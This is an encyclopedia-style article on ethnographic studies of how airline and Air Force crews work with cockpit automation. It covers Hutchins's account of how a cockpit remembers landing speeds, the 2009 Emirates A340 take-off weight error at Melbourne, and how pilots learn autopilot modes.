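# Ethnographic fieldwork on how Air Force personnel and commercial pilots work with automated systems

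## What the fieldwork is and what the machines do

Since the late 1980s, anthropologists, sociologists and a few researchers who were themselves pilots have accompanied flight crews to study how they work with automation. Some rode in airliner cockpits, while others sat in on drone training or spent long stretches with test pilots. Their method, ethnography, is the long, close observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews and documents. Automation here means a device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Airlines and the US Air Force adopted such devices early and gave them to highly trained crews. Both also keep records of what goes wrong, which readers can often use to check an observer's account.

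### What an observer does in a cockpit

On an airliner, the ethnographer usually sits in the jumpseat, a spare seat behind the two pilots, on an ordinary passenger flight. US rules forbid non-essential talk during taxi, takeoff, landing and most flying below 10,000 feet, so the ethnographer has to save questions for the cruise. Until then, the ethnographer writes field notes on who spoke, who touched which control, and what was on the displays at the time.

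Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), took up this work in the late 1980s after studying navigation teams on US Navy ships. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe riding in the jumpseat on flights, interviewing pilots, studying the operations manuals, and going through the training programs for two modern airliners. They call this approach cognitive ethnography. It rests on the idea of distributed cognition, the view that remembering and calculating can be spread across a group of people and their tools. The researcher therefore studies an event, such as a descent or a fuel leak, and asks how the crew used what they knew to get through it. A later project on Boeing aircraft at airlines outside North America also included interviews with managers and video of simulator training sessions, according to Hutchins's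 account on a UCSD page.

Hollan and colleagues report that pilots routinely put the test pattern up on the weather radar as a reminder that a final fuel transfer is in progress. The radar wasn't designed for this, but a transfer takes a while, and a test pattern on a weather screen is hard to overlook. The three researchers hold that only observation can discover a habit of this sort. That is a little strong, since a pilot might mention it in an interview, but the interviewer would have to know enough to ask, and people tend to leave out what they do without thinking. It also helps an observer to know what a fuel transfer is, and Hollan and colleagues insist that nothing replaces technical knowledge of the work under study.

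### What other methods would catch

Observing from the jumpseat is a poor way for an airline to learn how many of its pilots use the radar trick, and whether it works. The airline could survey hundreds of pilots and get a proportion, but only if somebody had already discovered the trick and thought to ask about it. Even then, what pilots report may differ from what they do at the end of a long day.

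A simulator experiment could test whether the trick works. An experimenter could let half the crews use the radar and deny it to the other half, interrupt everyone at the same moment, and count the forgotten transfers. With that much control, a researcher can argue that one thing caused another. But the flight is artificial, because the experimenter picks the scenario, the crew expects trouble, and nobody can get hurt. Hollan and colleagues accept that observation has limits. Ship's navigators told Hutchins that they feel a compass bearing as a direction relative to their own body, and some seemed to catch errors that way. Watching them could not establish what part the feeling played, but an experiment with expert navigators might.

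The two methods can also be combined. In *An integrative approach to understanding flight crew activity* (2013), Hutchins, Weibel and colleagues simultaneously recorded video, eye movements, speech and flight data in realistic flight simulators. People had to code the important events by hand, which took too much work for large studies until the team built software to align the recordings.

Accident investigators would learn of the radar trick only if a crew forgot a transfer and had an accident. Flight recorders can give them excellent evidence, timed to the second. But they start from flights that failed, already knowing the outcome, and learn little about the thousands on which the same habit did no harm. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, contrasts an old view, in which human error causes accidents and the investigator looks for bad decisions, with a newer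 one that treats error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. Investigators who take the newer view try to reconstruct why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Ethnographers ask nearly the same question, but investigators ask it after the event, sometimes when none of the crew survived.

### Plans, maps and the sociology of work

Much of this fieldwork draws on Suchman (1985), *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people struggling with a large Xerox copier that had a computerized "expert" to guide them. The work began as a Berkeley anthropology dissertation, done at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science. The copier's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans, so a machine could help by working out the user's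 plan. Suchman argued that people mostly act by responding to circumstances as they arise, which is called situated action, and use plans as one resource among others.

Suchman borrowed an illustration from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, current and stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argued that the European actually steers as the Trukese navigator does, whatever one might infer from the chart afterwards. Suchman wrote that a plan is more like a map than a model of the action. The mapmaker can leave things out because the traveler will also see the terrain, and nobody can tell from the map alone how the traveler matched it to the terrain.

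This applies in airline cockpits too. Crews follow written procedures closely, and safety depends on their doing so, but somebody still has to fit the procedure to the flight. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an airline that required its crews to make a passenger announcement when climbing or descending through 10,000 feet. This took one pilot's attention away just when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely to arrive, a problem that is easier to see from a cockpit jumpseat than in the written rule. The airline eventually dropped the requirement.

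Sociologists of work ask who does which task, who gives the orders, and what happens to an occupation's standing when a machine takes over part of the job. Elish (2018), in *24/7*, a dissertation on Air Force drone operations, treats war as labor that an organization divides up. The traditions overlap more than their names suggest. For example, Hutchins's study of how a cockpit remembers its landing speeds first appeared in French, in the journal *Sociologie du Travail*, according to the publication list on UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*.

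### The machines and their crews

An airliner's autoflight system consists of several devices that work together. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director draws cues on the pilots' displays to show where to point the nose. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and calculates the path to fly. The pilots enter targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a speed, and select modes. A mode is a setting that determines what the system controls and toward which target.

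Much of the difficulty comes from modes, because the airplane can behave differently in each one even when the target is the same. One mode holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose, while another holds it with engine power and leaves the nose free to follow a path. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will misjudge what the airplane does next. The flight displays show the names of the active modes, and the FAA wants pilots to check them after every change they select and after any distraction. The flight management system can also change modes without anyone touching a switch.

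Two pilots share this work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot monitoring as the one who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. That pilot also handles much of the radio and the checklists. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they hand over control aloud, one offering and the other accepting. Older texts call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA began to favor "pilot monitoring" in 2003, reasoning that it is better to describe pilots by what they are doing than by what they are not doing. An FAA advisory committee later quoted this reasoning.

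The regulator regards the pilot flying as controlling the airplane at all times, even with the autopilot on. If the airplane drifts slightly above its descent path, the monitoring pilot might call "one dot high", and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and fix the path. After two calls without a response, an airline's procedure may have the monitoring pilot announce a takeover, break off the landing and climb away. The fieldwork can examine how far crews follow these procedures.

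The Air Force calls its large drones remotely piloted aircraft, which is fairly accurate. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025) describes an aircraft that can weigh 10,500 pounds at takeoff and has a remote crew of two. The pilot flies it and commands the mission, while the sensor operator aims the camera and the targeting laser. They sit in a ground control station, a room or trailer of screens and controls, which may be on another continent. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes an arrangement in which a small crew near the theater of operations handles takeoff and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest by satellite link. Bentley's *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that if the link fails, the Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until a crew regains control. This is real but narrow autonomy, and Elish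 found that the "unmanned" drone of public imagination is very different from the actual aircraft, which needs constant human work to stay useful.

A fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, continually compares the jet's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to run out of room to recover and the pilot has not acted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control. Airline pilots choose when to engage an autopilot, but Auto-GCAS activates automatically, and a fighter pilot may go years without seeing it do so.

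### Automation, levels and trust

Researchers argued for decades over what counts as automation. MITRE's *Definition of Automation* cites a 1956 definition about replacing man by machine and a 1991 definition by Charles Billings about controlling a task "without human intervention". Billings's wording fits cockpits poorly, because pilots intervene all the time to change targets and switch modes. The usual definition today, repeated in the textbook chapter *Automation*, avoids this problem because its only test is whether a person used to do the task or conceivably could.

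Real equipment does not fit neatly on the ladder of levels that many writers use to rank automation, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. A pilot can steer by hand while the autothrottle manages the engines, or work the throttles by hand while the autopilot steers, and neither is clearly the higher level. The FAA now advises airlines against defining levels rigidly, except for everything on and everything off. In an exchange with their colleague Kaber, the automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning similarly agreed that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. "Level" is still useful shorthand, but it leaves out most of what an observer would write down about a particular flight.

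The vocabulary of trust is more useful, provided trust is kept separate from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior. A pilot may trust the autopilot but fly by hand for lack of time to set it up, or distrust it but leave it on because the airline says to. Because questionnaires measure trust and observers see reliance, neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

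Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Trust can also be more or less specific. A pilot might reasonably trust the autopilot to hold an altitude but be wary of how it manages a descent. Appropriate reliance means using automation as much as its actual abilities warrant.

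In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people rely on automation inappropriately, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring or poor judgment. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system failed and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation or switching it off, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks.

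They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Suppose a danger arises on one flight in 10,000, and a warning system catches it every time but also sounds wrongly on one flight in 100. Over 10,000 flights, crews will hear about 101 warnings, of which about 100 will be false. It is understandable if pilots learn to ignore that system. The term "nuisance activation" is slightly broader than "false alarm". It covers any warning or automatic action that the operator did not need, even if the device worked exactly as its engineers intended.

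Judging that a crew misused or disused a machine requires knowing what the machine could have done at that moment, which the crew often did not know. Investigators can easily apply these labels after a crash. Fieldwork can show why people relied on a device or turned it off, and sometimes their reasons are good.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

Researchers need permission to observe a cockpit or a drone squadron. An airline has to agree to carry the observer, and a captain can still refuse. The people researchers study are therefore not a random sample. The samples are also usually small, because each hour of observation takes many more hours to transcribe and code. Studying a handful of crews can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is across an industry.

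Fieldwork on the military also has to contend with secrecy. Elish spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 doing fieldwork entirely within the United States, among people who flew, planned or assessed Air Force drone operations. This was a good way to learn how they understood their work, but it could reveal little about what happened on the ground beneath the aircraft. Timothy Cullen's thesis on Reaper crews was released with redactions, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence.

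Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. Boeing paid for Hutchins's work with foreign airlines, and the stated aim was to help the company build safer and more efficient flight decks. The research on Auto-GCAS involved the Air Force's own laboratory. Researchers often couldn't get access without such backing, and it doesn't necessarily bias their findings. But a manufacturer that wants to know how pilots use its displays has less reason to pay for a study of whether airlines should buy them.

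Some of these researchers could fly the aircraft they studied, or a similar one. Cullen, for example, was an Air Force pilot. They understand the jargon, notice small departures from procedure, and get franker answers from colleagues, but they may miss what every pilot takes for granted. Suchman's introduction opens with the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's remark that anthropologists study exotic places partly to escape the "dulling sense of familiarity" that hides how people manage to understand one another at home. A pilot observing from the jumpseat is already familiar with the setting and so lacks that advantage.

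## How an airliner's crew and instruments remember landing speeds

Edwin Hutchins, one of the researchers who could fly, held a commercial pilot's certificate, had taken the full training course for the Boeing 747-400, and made more than 100 airline flights in the observer's seat over six years of NASA-funded research. Hutchins's best-known result concerns one small routine. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) examines how a crew works out the speeds for a landing and still has them available 15 minutes later, when the airplane begins to slow down.

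The paper gives a "somewhat stylized account" of a typical descent in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, rather than a transcript or description of a particular flight. Hutchins thought real observations would overwhelm non-pilots with technical detail. The steps come from a major airline's operations manual. Hutchins's flights, simulator recordings and interviews with pilots inform the explanations, but readers cannot inspect that material. The paper is therefore good evidence of how the task works but weak evidence of how often crews depart from the procedure. Hutchins reports never having seen a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds. That is reassuring, but 100 flights without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, which would be alarming in an airline.

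Hutchins treated the cockpit as a case of distributed cognition, asking which person or object holds each piece of information and how it gets from one to another. This approach is practical for fieldwork because an observer in the jumpseat can see a card, a dial or a pointing finger, but not a pilot's thoughts.

### Why the wing needs several minimum speeds

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and produces too little lift at low speed. To land, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, which makes the wing larger and changes its shape. If the airplane flies too slowly for the wing's current shape, the wing stalls. It abruptly loses lift and the airplane drops, which is very dangerous near the ground. Each setting of the slats and flaps therefore has its own minimum maneuvering speed, which includes a margin above the stall speed.

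The minimum speed also depends on the airplane's weight, so a crew cannot learn one set of speeds and use it every day. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, and lift grows with the square of the airspeed. For a given wing shape, the minimum speed therefore rises with the square root of the weight, and an airplane that is 10 percent heavier has to fly about 5 percent faster.

Fast air puts heavy loads on slats and flaps, so under the manual's procedure, crews wait to extend them until the airplane is near the minimum speed for its current setting. They have to do this within a fairly narrow range of speeds several times in a row. The landing speed is also a compromise, because a faster airplane is easier to control in the air but harder to stop on the runway.

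### From the weight to the dial

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew has little else to do, the pilot monitoring reads the airplane's weight from the fuel panel. The pilot then turns to a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds. If the airplane weighs 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens the booklet to the 122,000-pound card. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so the pilot doesn't have to calculate them.

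Before the crew selects a card, the booklet holds the speeds for every possible weight, and the fuel panel shows the weight of this particular airplane. Once the booklet is open to a card, it also shows which weight the crew chose. The pilot monitoring posts the card where both pilots can see it, normally a few inches below the fuel panel. Either pilot can later compare the two weights at a glance to check that the card is the right one for the airplane.

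The pilot monitoring then reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Flying mostly occupies the eyes, so it helps that the pilot flying can hear the speeds instead of having to read them. Spoken numbers don't last, though, so someone has to be listening when they are read out. The repetition lets the pilot monitoring hear which speeds the pilot flying is about to use.

Each pilot has an airspeed indicator, a round dial with a needle. Four small markers, which pilots call speed bugs, slide along its rim, and each pilot sets them to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Ordinary human memory is most vulnerable during this step, because the pilot must remember a number while finding its place on a scale where many tick marks are unnumbered. An interruption can make the pilot forget it. Hutchins suggests that swapping two digits is probably the most frequent mistake. Once the marker is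 set, the pilot no longer needs to remember the number.

| Marker at 122,000 pounds | What it marks | Wing setting needed below it |
|---|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted | Slats extended |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats only | Slats, with flaps at 11 to 15 degrees |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with flaps at 15 degrees | Slats, with flaps at 28 to 40 degrees |
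| 128 knots | Landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees | None: flying slower is dangerous |

### Slowing down by looking

The pilots then don't use the markers for ten or fifteen minutes. At about 7,000 feet above the airport, the airplane has to slow to speeds that require slats and flaps, and the needle moves counterclockwise toward the marker at 227. As the needle nears it, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The pilot monitoring checks that the speed is suitable and moves the handle to the matching label. They repeat this at the later markers. At some airlines, both pilots must also confirm that the slats are out before they let the speed fall below the first marker.

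Hutchins suspects that airlines originally divided the work this way so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, because the nose tends to pitch up or down as the flaps move. With this division, a second pilot also checks the speed before the flaps move.

On the final approach the crew runs a checklist that includes the markers. Each pilot compares the markers on one dial with those on the other and with the card, then confirms aloud that they are set and cross-checked. At 500 feet the pilot monitoring might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down". This means the airplane is 500 feet above the airport, four knots faster than intended, and descending at 700 feet per minute. The pilot flying can hear how the airspeed compares with the intended speed without looking at the dial.

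Without the markers, a pilot would have to remember four speeds and the wing setting that goes with each, read the needle's position as a number, and compare the numbers. The markers let the pilot just look at whether the needle is close to one of them. The pilot still has to remember what each marker means, because this isn't printed on the dial. A trained pilot sees the stretch between 227 and 177 as the range for slats alone, while a passenger would see an empty part of the dial.

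Pilots have found another shortcut that the designers did not plan. An orange pointer on the dial shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide in the range used for landing. The pilot monitoring has to speak up when the airspeed is more than five knots off target, and can check this without subtracting by seeing whether the needle touches the orange base. Hutchins asked the engineer who had specified the similar instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 about this, and learned that the specification did not give the width of the base. The engineers had drawn it to fit between two large tick marks, so that it would be easy to find and would never hide more than one of them.

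### Whether a cockpit can remember

Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the landing speeds, because the crew, the card and the dials together reliably produce the right speed at the right moment. He considered it a mistake to call the markers memory aids, since they don't improve a pilot's own memory, and a pilot who uses them may well recall less. In his view, a complete theory of human memory would not explain how the cockpit remembers, because so much of the work happens outside the pilots' heads.

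Hutchins bases the argument on an analysis of what the task demands. He did not test how well pilots could recall the speeds, and admits that without more evidence nobody can say how good or lasting their own memories are. Pilots read, hear and set these numbers several times, so some may know all four perfectly well. An experimenter could find out by covering the dials halfway through a simulated descent and asking pilots for the speeds.

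Some philosophers would object to saying that instruments "remember" speeds. *Distribuerad kognition*, a set of Swedish lecture slides (Dahlbäck, 2021), pairs Hutchins's work with a dispute over the "extended mind". Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner relies on it in the right way. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in 2001 that this confuses the mind with its tools. In their view, a thought has meaning in its own right, whereas marks on paper have only the meaning people give them. By that standard, a marker at 177 knots doesn't remember anything, because its meaning comes from the pilots who set and read it.

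Hutchins can answer that, as the paper defines the word, a system has a "memory" if it creates a record, keeps it, and later uses it to organize what happens. This definition is broad enough to include a kitchen with a shopping list on the door. Hutchins (2013) treats distributed cognition and the extended mind as related but different perspectives. Clark and Chalmers ask how far one person's mind extends, while Hutchins asks how information moves through the whole cockpit, which a researcher can study without deciding where anyone's mind ends. This reply seems sufficient. A reader who prefers "record-keeping" to "memory" can substitute it throughout without losing any of the account of the MD-80.

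The objection does point to a practical difference between people and records. A pilot who recalls a speed may also feel that it is too low for such a heavy airplane, but a marker set to the wrong speed shows no sign of the error. If nobody feels that the speed is wrong, somebody will notice the error only by comparing the marker with a conflicting record.

### How one pilot catches what the other misses

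Much of what crews say aloud sets up such comparisons. Hutchins's later paper *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* describes a procedure that a major airline introduced in the late 1980s because its crews were flying at wrong altitudes. One pilot enters the new altitude in a small window on the instrument panel, announces it, and keeps pointing at the window until the other pilot has read the number aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities for the crew to notice a mistake, compared with four in the standard procedure, though doubling the opportunities doesn't necessarily double the number of mistakes caught.

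Both pilots also listen to air traffic control whenever they can, although only one of them answers. If that pilot doesn't reply to an instruction, the other will notice, because both know a reply is due. Hutchins and Klausen (1996), in *Distributed cognition in an airline cockpit*, studied this kind of teamwork through a crew's talk and gestures, including how one crew member picks up what another has missed. Their study is closer to raw evidence than the stylized MD-80 descent because it draws on what a particular crew said and did, but it covers only one crew in a flight simulator.

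Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson reported in 2004 that airline crews observed in flight detected fewer than half of their own errors. The pilot who had not made the error was better placed to catch it, which supports having a second pilot. Checklists and similar defenses caught only 0.8 percent of errors. An earlier study by Sarter and Alexander had found that people most often caught their own slips, but it used reports that pilots had filed themselves, so it left out every error that nobody noticed.

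Hutchins notes that comparing two records of a speed exposes an error when the records come from different sources or processes. If one pilot copies a wrong number from the other, the records will match and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### A wrong weight that passed every check

On the night of March 20, 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The crew used a laptop with no data connection to the airplane's systems to calculate take-off speeds, which depend on weight much as landing speeds do. The airplane's flight computer gave the take-off weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and type 362.9, but typed 262.9.

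The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what followed from the cockpit voice recorder, documents and interviews. ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) also gives the results the laptop produced when investigators entered each weight:

| | At 262.9 tonnes (used) | At 362.9 tonnes (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Safe speed for the initial climb | 154 knots | 173 knots |
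| Temperature setting used to reduce thrust | 74°C | 43°C |
| "Green dot" speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

The temperature is a made-up value that crews enter to spare the engines on take-off, and a higher value produces less thrust. The first officer thought 74 looked high and intended to check it, but got distracted and assumed a later check would catch any mistake. The calculation had taken 26 seconds, while other people in the cockpit chatted.

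The first officer copied the results onto the flight plan and, after a discussion of the departure route, handed the laptop to the captain. The captain spent about half a minute checking the entries. During that time, both pilots responded to an unrelated remark, and the first officer was getting ready to read back the departure clearance. The pilots were supposed to compare the weights in the laptop and the flight computer aloud, but they didn't.

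Next, the captain typed the laptop's speeds into the flight computer and read them out while the first officer compared them with the flight plan. They matched because both sets had come from the laptop. This check could catch a typing error between the laptop and the flight computer, but not a wrong weight.

The crew had two better chances to catch the error within about the next minute. The first officer read 361.9 tonnes from the flight computer, then read the weight written on the flight plan, which had come from the laptop. The first officer said "326.9", immediately corrected this to 362.9, and changed the written figure to match, thinking it was a copying mistake. The correction removed the cockpit's best clue to the error but left the laptop's speeds unchanged, still calculated for a lighter airplane.

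The other chance to catch the error was the green dot speed, at which the airplane gets the most lift for its drag with flaps and landing gear retracted. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it makes a good test of whether two calculations used the same weight. The correct weight was 38 percent larger than the one typed, so by the square-root rule the speed should have been about 17.5 percent higher. The flight computer's 265 knots was 17.8 percent above the laptop's 225. The procedure allowed a difference of two knots. The first officer read out 265, and the captain, who had read out 225 a little earlier, accepted it. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5.

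At 145 knots, the captain called for the first officer to raise the nose, but the airplane did not lift off and its tail struck the runway. The captain applied full thrust, and the airplane ran off the end of the runway and took off over the grass beyond, hitting a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely, and nobody reported an injury. They had not been in a rush, since the airplane had left the gate seven minutes early.

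### Why nobody noticed

An ethnographic study of take-off speeds, based on flight observations, interviews, documents and 22 failures, looked for the source of errors in how people and equipment work together rather than in careless pilots. Its argument fits Melbourne well. Every record in a cockpit is partial, and the pilots have to interpret what it means. Crews also do not work through the steps in the order that procedures assume, because the timing of clearances and paperwork varies. A check can also be accurate but inadequate, as when the pilots carefully compared the laptop's speeds with a copy of the same speeds.

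Hutchins had assumed that crews compare speeds with what is typical for a given weight. Such a comparison might have helped the Emirates crew sense that the numbers were wrong, but they flew three versions of the A330 and A340, with maximum take-off weights from 230 to 372 tonnes. The ATSB examined 87 of the four pilots' flights over two months and found that take-off speeds varied by more than 50 knots. All four had seen values very close to the wrong ones in the same type of airplane. The captain and first officer told investigators that such figures had become "just numbers".

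Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, find another hazard in flying several aircraft types. They recorded pilots in simulator assessments and discussed the recordings with them afterward. They argue that Hutchins's account leaves out the body. Much of flying consists of practiced sequences of movement, which they call kinetic melodies, and a sequence learned in one cockpit can start in another where it doesn't belong. Their evidence adds to Hutchins's account, although it explains Melbourne less well. The ATSB traced the danger there to a lost sense of what the numbers should be, and a pilot who flew only one type could have made the same typing error.

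A similar error happened without a laptop in Auckland in 2003, when the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote the weight on a paper card as 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400. The airplane's flight computer had calculated speeds from the correct weight, but the captain replaced them with the speeds on the card, which differed by about 20 knots. The computer accepted the change without a warning, and the airplane struck its tail on take-off.

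The ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* documents 31 accidents and incidents of this general kind between 1989 and mid-2009. The worst, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, killed all seven people aboard a cargo 747. In some cases the mistake began with a dispatcher on the ground. The collection shows that this failure recurs across airlines and airplane types, but like other accident records, it cannot show how likely a crew is to catch a wrong weight.

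### When a computer supplies the speeds

Computers have changed how crews obtain and see their speeds. In many newer cockpits, a speed tape, a vertical strip with a moving scale, has replaced the round dial. The tape gives the current speed accurately, but Hutchins points out that it looks much the same whether the airplane is fast or slow, and usually shows only part of the range of safe speeds. A pilot could see the whole range at once on the dial, and could judge the needle's position even from the corner of an eye. Pilots said the tapes made them uncomfortable, but they couldn't explain why.

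Hutchins's explanation is plausible, but he based it on an analysis of how pilots use the two displays, not on measurements of their errors. Computer displays can offer the same advantages as the round dial. Boeing produced a digital version that kept the dial's useful features and labeled the markers, so pilots no longer had to supply the meanings. Another computer display draws a green arc on the map where the airplane will reach its chosen altitude. To meet an altitude restriction, a pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the required point. In an older cockpit, the pilot would have had to do two divisions mentally. Like the markers, the arc lets pilots look instead of calculate, and both pilots can see it.

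Entries into the flight computer are harder to share than a posted speed card, which anyone in the cockpit could see. Each pilot has a separate keypad and screen, and captains in a 1989 study by Earl Wiener complained that they had trouble supervising first officers because they could not easily see the first officer's screen. Airlines therefore have to make pilots announce what they type so that both know what was entered. A similar lack of visibility contributes to confusion over autopilot modes.

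The calculation now draws on more sources. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the weight combines a figure from the airline's dispatchers with fuel readings from the airplane's gauges. Training slides from NASA describe a common arrangement in which the crew types the take-off weight into a portable computer and enters the resulting speeds into the flight computer by hand. The flight computer also calculates its own, less refined speeds from its own weight figure. This is more complicated than opening a booklet, but it provides two separate calculations to compare.

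A computer can be programmed to make that comparison, and a conversation won't distract it. After Melbourne, according to an update to the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009), Airbus modified its laptop software and began developing a program to check automatically whether the figures that crews enter are consistent. To help pilots regain some feel for the numbers, the ATSB asked the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, in December 2011 to consider writing guidance on which take-off speeds to expect at which weights, especially for crews who fly more than one type of airplane.

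## How airline pilots learn and lose track of the autopilot

Experienced airline pilots must retrain when they change to a new type of airplane. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the course for the Boeing 737-300, a highly automated jet. It combined classroom teaching, computer lessons and simulator sessions, and ended with a four-hour check in a simulator. Pilots who passed could operate the autoflight system, but many learned to predict what it would do only later, on passenger flights. The aviation journalist Learmount reported in the 1990s that, according to the co-chair of an FAA review team, most pilots learned to handle automation on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

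Nadine Sarter, who worked on human factors with David Woods at Ohio State University, sat in on 15 simulator sessions with ten crews who were training to switch to the Boeing 737-300. Nearly all the trouble with basics, such as typing data in the right format, came in the early sessions. In the later ones, the pilots' mistakes and questions showed that they had learned the steps for standard tasks without understanding how the parts of the system affected one another. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff but be unable to use that knowledge when the crew had to abandon the takeoff.

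In six of the ten crews, one pilot had flown a computerized cockpit before and the other had not. The experienced pilot often had to wait while the other worked through the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing the training.

### What a mode name leaves out

Pilots have many modes to learn. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), an industry magazine, counted about 25 on a typical airliner, covering engine thrust, turns, and climbs and descents.

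Hutchins worked through what a Boeing pilot has to do to understand one autopilot mode. The pilot presses a button to have the computer manage the descent, and on some models a light comes on in the button. The light may mean only that the mode is armed, or waiting to take over. To see whether it is engaged, the pilot has to look at the mode display, which might read "VNAV SPD". That name doesn't include the target speeds and altitudes, which are on two different pages of the flight computer. It also doesn't indicate whether the system will hold the speed with the engines or by raising and lowering the nose.

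This matters as soon as the pilot wants to change something. Suppose a controller asks the crew to descend faster. Hutchins compared what the same action does in two descent modes:

| Pilot's action | Path mode (VNAV PTH) | Speed mode (MCP SPD) |
|---|---|---|
| Select a higher speed | Faster descent | Faster descent |
| Extend the speed brakes | Slower descent | Faster descent |
| Disconnect the autothrottle and add thrust | Faster descent | Slower descent |

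Speed brakes are panels on the wing that add drag. In the speed mode, the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the brakes slow the airplane, the autopilot lowers the nose, and the airplane descends more steeply. In the path mode, the autopilot keeps the airplane on a fixed slope, so the brakes make it descend that slope more slowly and lose fewer feet per minute. Thrust has the opposite effect in each mode. A pilot who is wrong about the mode can therefore take a sensible action and get the opposite of what they intended.

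### Eighteen months on the A320

Barbara Holder and Edwin Hutchins followed 15 pilots at a large US airline who were moving to the Airbus A320 from older or less automated jets. Hutchins (2007) reports in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* that the researchers interviewed them at up to four points: in the first days of training, in the first few months of airline flying, and after about a year and about 18 months. They asked the pilots to recall their most recent flight as pilot flying, and paired about half of the interviews with a jumpseat ride. The transcripts came to 336,000 words.

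The A320 has two kinds of modes. In a selected mode, the pilot dials in a target, such as a heading or a rate of descent, and the airplane follows it. In a managed mode, the flight computer supplies the targets. The pilots had the most difficulty with managed descent. Here the computer works out a path that stays within the altitude limits along the route and is just steep enough for the airplane to keep to its planned speeds with the engines idling. To predict what the airplane will do, a pilot has to think about the path, speed and thrust together.

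Hutchins tracked 22 terms related to autoflight, counting how often pilots used each and which other words they used near it. After a year, the pilots talked more about selected modes than managed ones. By 18 months they were talking more about managed modes than before, but still less than about selected modes, and they hadn't fully grasped managed descent. The method reasonably assumes that people talk most about what is prominent in their thinking, though a pilot might also talk about a mode because it is baffling. The sample shrank to 14, then 13, then 7, so the 18-month finding is based on only seven people.

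UC San Diego's *After 18 months in service* reports that the pilots still knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, even though they lacked a complete picture of how it behaved. They got by with a few simple ideas, some of them physical, like pulling the thrust back. In their 2001 paper on the study, Holder and Hutchins reported that nobody had taught the pilots these ideas in training. In a pilots' forum thread about that paper's abstract, one pilot recalled being "pretty sure the Bus was trying to kill me" for the first couple of hundred hours. This is only an anecdote, but it helps explain why a pilot might settle for a few ideas that work.

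Rules of thumb like these work until flight conditions differ from those in which the pilot learned them. The researchers concluded that the most complex modes needed better teaching, and worked with the airline and Airbus to redesign the computer lesson on managed descent, according to UC San Diego.

### Wiener's pilots, and the same questions ten years later

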